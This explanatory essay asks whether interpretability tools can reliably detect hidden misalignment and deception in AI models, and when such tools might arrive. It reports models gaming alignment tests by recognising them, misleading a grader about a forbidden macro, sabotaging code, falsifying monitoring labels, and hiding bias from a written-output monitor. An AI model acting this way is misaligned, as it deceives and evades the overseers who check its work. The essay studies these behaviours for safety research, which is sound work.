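A developer could make 350 misaligned models by further training copies of an existing model. But tests on those models would measure how well the tool finds flaws that researchers planted, and the safety case depends on how well it finds flaws that arise by accident. If the two kinds of flaws look different inside a model, testing on more planted ones will not show how well the tool finds accidental ones.

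*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to get a result. Many apparent examples have simpler explanations. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door open, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that catches such habits might miss strategic deception, and one that misses them might still catch it.

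Role-play also makes it hard to tell which answers to label as lies. One prompt in a widely used honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a security incident to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture between lines of dialogue, so it may have taken the exercise for fiction. Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If Gemini believed this, it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

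Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by training known beliefs and known lies into a model, but concluded that this mostly shifts the difficulty to checking whether the training worked. Ordinary training changes what a model does but may not change what it believes. Researchers can train a model on documents that present a false claim as true, but they still have to check whether it now believes the claim. If they also train it to conceal the belief, they lose the most obvious check, which is to ask it. A partial solution is to choose beliefs that affect other behaviour. Researchers have trained models that will not state what they believe about a user's gender but still act on that belief.

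Researchers could also use only cases in which the model wrote down its intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think labels based on these statements are sound for current models. But a detector that does well on these cases might recognise only deception that the model puts into words, and developers want interpretability tools largely for the cases where it doesn't.

How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. A tool therefore has no single miss rate, even for planted flaws. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter standards for test models, which should show the intended behaviour reliably and otherwise stay as capable as the original. Its survey of earlier work shows that researchers usually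 measured whether the planted behaviour appeared but seldom whether the model's activations still looked natural, which is a serious gap when the tool being tested reads activations.

A tool tested on planted flaws might still work on natural ones. Smith and colleagues accept this and object only that nobody can currently check. Natural examples may be getting easier to find. In July 2026 Anthropic described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Researchers would still have to work out whether the model in each case was pursuing a plan or had picked up a bad habit in training.

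### New models and spoiled detectors

Even if a developer passed all these tests, it would have validated its tool on only one model. The next model has different weights, so researchers have to refit the tool and decide again where in the network to look. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* mentions a plain-English tool that missed a known flaw in a test model because researchers had applied it to a poorly chosen layer. More generally, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that current methods perform poorly when conditions differ from those in which researchers developed them.

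The tests may not transfer from one model to another either. In one test, the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. A model that knows the answer but gives a wrong one appears to be deceiving the user. But Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues warn that even if a test works well for one model, researchers need to check it by hand before using it on another. A developer may therefore have to repeat much of the validation with misaligned copies of each new model while competitors are releasing theirs.

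Developers can also spoil a good detector by training against it. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever the detector raises an alarm. The alarms will stop if the model no longer forms harmful plans, but they will also stop if it represents those plans in a way the detector misses. The training rewards both outcomes equally, so the absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that the model has no harmful plans.

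Smith and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a monitor read a model's written output. Researchers rewarded the model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while the monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. To guard against this, Grosse's sketches include the precaution of not training on the features that the safety case will need. A developer that keeps retraining until a scan finds no problems has a milder version of the same problem, because it is partly selecting for models whose problems the tool misses.

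### Nanda's case against relying on it

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper on deception detectors and runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not find deceptive AI with high reliability. He was criticising a view he had once held, that only interpretability can establish that a model is honest, because a clever deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear but would have much more difficulty faking its internal computations. Nanda thought that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he was not attached to the figure. If that means a miss rate of 0.1%, the sample-size formula gives about 3,000 test models.

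His argument has several premises:

- **The tools miss things.** They reconstruct activations with errors, and researchers can misread the features they find.
- **Progress is hard to measure.** Without ground truth, researchers rely on substitute measures of varying quality.
- **Models are messy.** Alongside some clean structure, they seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but could not be sure.
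- **It is hard to prove a negative.** Researchers might find evidence of deception, but failing to find any says little unless they know how much of the model they have understood. Nanda asked whether 99% would be enough, or 99.99%.
- **Most of the best results come from small or old models.** He considered this problem solvable, probably with a lot of help from AI.
- **A capable model might learn to make its computations unreadable** to the particular tools its developers use.

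The argument rests mainly on the difficulty of proving a negative. The scan calculation supports it, since an alarm from a mediocre tool is much stronger evidence than a clean result. One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they addressed. Nanda thought that running only the understood part might help if it were possible, but doubted that it was, and worried that a superintelligent model could hide something in the part that people believed they understood.

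One reader replied instead that if each generation of models helps to build the next, developers may only need to know whether deception is rising or falling, rather than prove that it is absent. That is easier to measure, but it helps only if a modest amount of deception is survivable in the meantime. The reader admitted that this argument rested on further assumptions.

One reader challenged the comparison with behavioural tests, because even an unreliable internal tool might separate a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers. Another thought that published experiments made behavioural methods look too good, because companies put much more training into making their products seem friendly than researchers put into their test models. Nanda agreed in principle. He had also suggested that reading a model's written reasoning was probably easier than interpretability, but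 others doubted that this option would last. Lindsey and Taylor and colleagues have since reported that it has weakened, which supports those doubts but does not make interpretability more reliable.

Simple detectors scored 95–99% in one study of deception, but Nanda said he would be shocked if such methods gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. He was less sure about the distant future. He said his pessimism was a forecast about human research, and that he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

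Nanda still wanted developers to invest in interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that a tool that picks up 90% of the concepts a model is using, and does so 90% of the time, should be a real help if other techniques fill the gaps. Detectors that take little compute could screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a more demanding check. Interpretability could also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers could then test in other ways.

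In the scan example, suppose a developer layers three different methods, each as weak as the original tool, and their errors are independent. Together they would miss only 0.8% of misaligned models, and a clean result from all three would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 0.1%. But about one sound model in seven would set off at least one false alarm.

Independence is a demanding assumption, though, because a model that recognises tests and conceals its aims well might get past all three methods. If one misaligned model in ten could do that, three clean results would leave the chance of misalignment above 1%, however reliably each method caught the rest. The developer could estimate how often the methods fail together by running all of them on the same misaligned models, but it would again be relying on planted flaws as substitutes for natural ones.

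## What can interpretability tools do today, and what do they miss?

Today's interpretability tools can help explain why a model did something odd, and they have exposed weaknesses in the tests that developers run before release. Nobody has used them to show that a frontier model is free of dangerous aims, or measured how often they would miss such an aim if it arose by accident. They work best when researchers already have a strange behaviour to explain and another way to check the answer.

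### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

For several years the field put much of its effort into the sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks activations down into features. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and is trained to rebuild each activation as closely as possible by adding together only a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest to work out what it stands for.

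Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on this method. Researchers found designs with lower error, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was unclear what this meant for the tool's usefulness. They learned far more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved mostly false. The method also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

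Sparse autoencoders often performed worse than much simpler methods, including linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts. Researchers add or subtract it while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a concept. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that these methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. He thought sparse autoencoders were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations researchers had not expected.

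A safety plan needs both monitoring for known dangers and audits for unknown aims. Probes suit monitoring if researchers have good labelled examples, but these are scarce for strategic deception. Audits need unexpected ideas, and even with a tool that supplies them, researchers may not have thought of everything.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

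As Nanda describes it, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and those on a prompt about talking to a real user. They subtracted this vector while the model took the alignment tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues.

So the original 0% was poor evidence of safety, and a black-box test alone would not have revealed this unless the model had mentioned its suspicions. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of the test. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour for unrelated reasons.

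Nanda also noted that this result needed only a subtraction, and that years of work on reverse-engineering had contributed almost nothing to it. A developer can therefore get some safety benefit from a model's internals long before anyone understands them. The benefit here was a better test, which could not certify that the model was safe.

### Searching for a planted motive

Anthropic built a model with a hidden aim to test whether its tools could uncover it. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, ranging from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal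 this.

The model's hidden motive was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. To win the game, an auditor had to discover that motive, and listing the model's odd habits was not enough.

In 2025 Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the motive. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Some interpretability tools could help an auditor find the motive, but Anthropic says they did so by leading the auditor back to the training data. In later experiments with automated auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped if researchers had trained it on the same data as the model, but not if its training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study.

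This makes the result weaker evidence about natural misalignment. The sparse autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for a document that revealed the model's aim. There may be no such document if an aim arises by accident from millions of ordinary examples.

### Putting activations into words

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, was meant to avoid that problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure its success by the share of variation that survives when one copy of the model puts an activation into words and another rebuilds it:

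share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Initial training of the two copies on summaries written by another Claude model brings the score to about 0.3–0.4, and full training raises it to 0.6–0.8. The rebuilt activation therefore still lacks 20–40% of the variation, and the score does not measure whether the missing part matters for safety.

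The method has already helped with real problems. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, often before the text gave any plausible clue. Researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

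In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that forbade macros, then added a line to its script asserting that it had not used one. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Developers want this kind of evidence from white-box methods, though it comes from a single transcript.

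The explanations need careful reading even when they mention deception. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. References to deception appeared in the explanations only as the model wrote its answer, not beforehand, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A second method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported the view that the model had worked out 491 itself and relied on that result.

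Anthropic also tried the method in the auditing game, using AI agents as auditors. Without access to any training data, the agents found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with only other tools. If attempts failed independently, ten attempts with the autoencoder would produce at least one correct report 72–80% of the time. Anthropic could tell which reports were correct because it had planted the motive, but a developer auditing a model outside the game would have to pick out the correct report without knowing the motive in advance.

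The new tool's advantage also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the tool did not help. It did help when they could search all the training data, because they tended to search the later stages and overlook the relevant documents.

### Checking the explanations

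Anthropic's earlier figures on test awareness did not show whether the tool was measuring the model's suspicion or just reacting to artificial-looking text. To separate the two, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They also left the text of six tests unchanged and steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was in a test. The measured suspicion moved in the expected direction on all six.

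The steering experiment is better evidence, because the text did not change. But the activations that the tool described included the steering vector, so the tool may have detected the vector rather than a change in what the model believed.

In another test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected this suspicion, partly because researchers had applied the tool to only 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from responses thousands of tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. This is one of the few cases in which researchers had independent evidence of what the model was thinking, and the tool missed much of it.

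Longer training did not reduce invented details in the explanations. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers established both patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about a model's private reasoning.

The method is also limited by how much compute it needs. Training the tool for Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so reading a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Sampling a few tokens takes less compute but can miss things, as the blackmail test shows.

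The Jacobian lens takes less compute and reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian records how much each output would change after a small change in each input. Researchers average many Jacobians into a single table of numbers per layer, which they can multiply by any activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations first and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

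### Are neurons readable after all?

Some of the evidence for reading neurons directly, without a second model, now comes from language models. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole.) Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

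That would be a large change from 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also thinks that many neurons only seem to have unrelated functions because researchers have not seen how they developed. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence.

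The 90% figure depends on how strong a neuron's response must be to count, and on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise and says he included it mainly because early readers wanted a rough figure.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offered more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert networks at each step, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description alone, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong responses well enough to repair 73%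 of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

The critical study *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, tested whether the first of these results holds more widely. In 23 open models, it measured how many neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. Within a model family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

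The study also questioned the original 7.8% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contains many specialised networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Goodfire had not counted one expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. A more efficient way of choosing which neurons to keep reduced this to 12%, still about 1.5 times the original figure.

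The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are, since each expert receives tokens that the router has already sorted. In two other models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The critics had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used.

None of this refutes Cammarata's estimate, because his critics counted how many neurons a model needs, not how many have one main job. They plan to study the second question separately. Both sides could be right if large models use a great many neurons that are individually easy to interpret. An independent test would be especially valuable because the claim has attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work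 during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

### Why readable neurons would not be a safety guarantee

If Cammarata is right and his figures apply to the largest Gemma 3 model, understanding a high percentage of its neurons could still leave thousands unexplained. For example, if 2–4% of the 286,000 neurons it needs for each token were not yet understood, that would be about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons. The calculation is only illustrative, because it combines figures from different models and treats poles as neurons.

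Averages are also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a model sabotaged code only in circumstances that arise once in ten million tokens, researchers could switch off the activations responsible and hardly change its average prediction error. A small rise in error therefore does not show that the discarded activations are unimportant for safety. Similarly, a description of a neuron may distinguish the texts that activate it most strongly from random ones without covering the unusual cases.

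The harder problem is that a model's aim may not be represented in any one neuron. A neuron that responds to deception might be active while a model reads a crime novel, explains how to spot a fraud, or plans to mislead its developer. To tell these cases apart, researchers must know how the neuron interacts with others that represent the listener, the facts and the model's next action. Neurons are also only part of a language model. Its attention layers, which move information between parts of the text, do much of the combining of these representations.

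Researchers have found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammatical task. They could test this explanation because they knew exactly what the model was doing. A safety case would need an equally testable explanation for behaviour that nobody has seen, and would also have to show that no other group of neurons could produce that behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

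Nanda's team concluded in December 2025 that it should stop aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that seem important for making advanced AI safe, that suit the skills of interpretability researchers, and that it can study on today's models. It measures progress on proxy tasks, where better results should reflect progress towards the real goal. For example, a team that wants future models not to recognise when they are being tested can measure how well it suppresses that recognition in today's models.

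The team gave two reasons. The first was that AI progress had created new problems and made it possible to study behaviour that earlier models did not show. The second was that the field's record suggested incomplete understanding could be useful, while near-complete understanding still seemed far away. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". The team did not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment.

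Some researchers thought this was a mistake. One commenter argued that people can rarely predict how a major scientific discovery will be useful, and that demanding results within ten years would discourage the curiosity that leads to such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability must always compete with black-box methods on short-term measures, researchers will keep whichever methods score well and neglect the goal of understanding models. It considers natural language autoencoders an example of this failure, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may be invented.

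The critics have a point that a tool whose own workings are opaque is a weak basis for a guarantee. But Nanda's experience with sparse autoencoders supports his position on method. His team spent months improving a score without learning whether the tool was useful, and a developer could easily mistake such a score for evidence of safety.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had a long-term programme to break networks into parts and explain how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and turning activations into text was proving easier.

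He also said that Anthropic increasingly needed interpretability for current problems. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often needed to know what the model was thinking when it acted, or what in its situation had led to the action. The team also wanted to predict how training would affect a model's behaviour in new situations, because efforts to improve Claude's character often worked only in a narrow range of situations.

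Another reason was that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Besides the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning is still useful, however. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight, but the case suggests that developers can gain a lot by using the black-box methods they already have.

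In the same incident, the outside investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Even an excellent interpretability tool could not have helped them without the model or a record of its activations.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. This is a notable step, since in May it had called natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. But Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is a fair reading of the experiments.

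Both of these leading teams now put less weight on the near-complete understanding hoped for in some early safety plans. A plan that still depends on such understanding needs a result that is no longer either team's main goal.

### Where each ability has been demonstrated

The table separates results on frontier models of their time from results on test models and open models.

| Task | Evidence so far | Main limitation |
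|---|---|---|
| **Shown on frontier models** | | |
| Suggest a cause for strange behaviour | Led researchers to faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's language switching | Explanations contain errors and need independent checks |
| Reduce a model's awareness of tests | Misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to roughly 8% | The correction was partial, and 8% may not be the true rate |
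| Detect reasoning that a model did not write down | Found signs that Claude Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader | Nobody knows how many such cases the tool misses |
| **Shown only on test models or open models** | | |
| Find a planted motive without training data | Agents succeeded in 12–15% of attempts on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Researchers chose the motive and knew the right answer |
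| Predict a neuron's activity from a short description | 95% accuracy against random text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | It does not reveal what the whole model is trying to do |
| **Not shown** | | |
| Detect accidental strategic deception with a known miss rate | None | Researchers lack enough reliable examples to measure it |
| Establish that a frontier model has no dangerous hidden aim | None | Researchers would have to rule out aims they had not thought of |

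## Will the tools arrive before they are needed?

Relying on a missing tool would matter much less if it were sure to arrive before anyone needed it. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability was in a race with the growing intelligence of AI models. He thought interpretability had a real chance of winning but might be too late. The tool arrives first 37.5% of the time under timing assumptions close to his. That figure depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives, which forecasters disagree about widely.

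### Amodei's bet

Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan highly likely to find many kinds of problem in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around the model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug.

In 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also had a nearer goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he was very concerned about using such systems without understanding them better. On his dates, powerful AI might arrive three to nine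 years before the MRI.

Amodei was optimistic because researchers could now follow some of the steps in a model's reasoning, which they could not do a year earlier. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, they could see "Dallas" activate "Texas", and "Texas" help to activate "Austin". But although Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, it believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would mean it had found about 3% of them at best.

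To gain time, he proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He believed that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to strengthen interpretability before building truly powerful AI. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach that point at the same time, and he thought competition would then make any slowdown essentially impossible.

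In a footnote, though, Amodei doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down, because AI is worth so much money. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. This makes the proposal partly circular, since developers would need good tools to find the evidence that would persuade them to wait for good tools. But a mediocre tool might be enough, since its alarms can still be strong evidence. Anthropic's recent pause in general releases also suggests that a company can slow down before interpretability tools are finished.

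### The 2027 goal in December 2026

"By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, so Anthropic has either a few weeks or about 13 months left. On the public evidence, it is not close to meeting its goal, because Lindsey's team does not yet trust the tools as a primary line of defence and nobody knows how often they catch problems that arise naturally.

Anthropic has made progress, however. Amodei's main example of interpretability finding a flaw was an exercise in which one team had planted it. A year later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described using their tool to diagnose real problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The interpretability team's new priorities may also help. They are to catch bad behaviour during training and use, and to trace its causes, which is closer to the goal of detecting most problems than fully explaining a model's mechanisms would be.

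Even meeting the goal would not be enough for many safety cases. A tool that caught just over half of all misaligned models would arguably detect "most" problems. But with the 10% prior and 5% false alarm rate from the earlier scan example, a clean result would lower the chance of misalignment only to about 5.5%.

### How soon will developers need the tool?

Developers will need interpretability tools when they have to rule out hidden misalignment in a model and their other evidence is no longer good enough. Nobody can know that date in advance, so forecasts of AI capabilities are the closest substitute.

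METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that rate continued, models would complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, by autumn 2028, more than a year before the earliest date in Amodei's bet.

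The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that the analysis could not test and that could change the doubling time too.

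The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may therefore have been easier than it looked.

A larger problem is that companies' own work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI would become able to complete year-long tasks about 18 months later, in spring 2030. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would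 make the delay longer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on when AI will take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

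Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

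*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a workable plan whichever of them is right.

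### A simple race

Suppose the tool is equally likely to arrive on any date from the start of 2030 to the start of 2035. Suppose also that the need has a 50% chance of arising before 2030, a 25% chance of arising during those five years, again with every date equally likely, and a 25% chance of arising later. The tool's dates come from Amodei's bet. The chances for the need are invented, but they fall between the faster and slower forecasts.

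If the need arises before 2030, the tool is always late. If both arrive during the five years, each is equally likely to come first. If the need arises later, the tool is always in time. So:

chance that the tool comes first = (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 1) = 37.5%

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that somebody will certainly build the tool by 2035. If there were a 20% chance that nobody ever built it, the estimate would fall to 30%. If researchers instead needed a year after building it to show that it worked, the estimate would be at most 33%.

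The effect of a delay also depends on when the early needs arise. Suppose they are spread evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029. The table shows how this effect changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the tool comes first |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 37.5% |
| Everyone delays the need by one year | 44% |
| Everyone delays the need by two years | 52% |
| Interpretability research doubles in speed from 2027, and AI development does not | 56.5% |
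| Both double in speed from 2027 | 37.5% |
| Faster AI: the need has an 80% chance of arising before 2030, 10% during the five years and 10% later | 15% |
| Slower AI: those chances are 20%, 15% and 65% | 72.5% |

A two-year delay makes a real difference, but not for the earliest needs. A need that would have arisen in 2027 arises in 2029 instead, when the tool still doesn't exist. A need due in 2028 or 2029 moves to 2030 or 2031, when the tool has on average only a 20% chance of being ready. If all the early needs arose before 2028, the same delay would raise the chance that the tool arrives in time only to 45.5%. Amodei's plan to use a lead to delay is therefore least useful if AI progresses as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect. The plan also requires interpretability researchers to keep working at full speed while the rest of the field waits.

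Faster research would help more, but only if AI sped up interpretability more than it sped up AI development. In the example, if interpretability research went twice as fast, the tool would arrive between the middle of 2028 and the start of 2031. If AI development also went twice as fast, every date would come proportionally earlier, and the tool would be no more likely to arrive before it was needed.

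AI may help less with interpretability than with coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has worked best in fields like those two, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

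Interpretability includes work that is easy to score and work that is hard to score. AI can already describe large numbers of neurons, and a computer can check how accurately a tool rebuilds an activation. But nobody has an automatic way to check whether a tool has correctly identified strategic deception. AI could therefore produce tools with better scores long before anyone had good reason to trust them. The disadvantage on hard-to-score work may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on such tasks.

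### How far should anyone trust these dates?

Forecasts of AI progress have recently been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described in detail how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%.

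The group's forecasts then moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts sharply. A speed-up as large as the one they now inferred from METR's assessment had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their August models.

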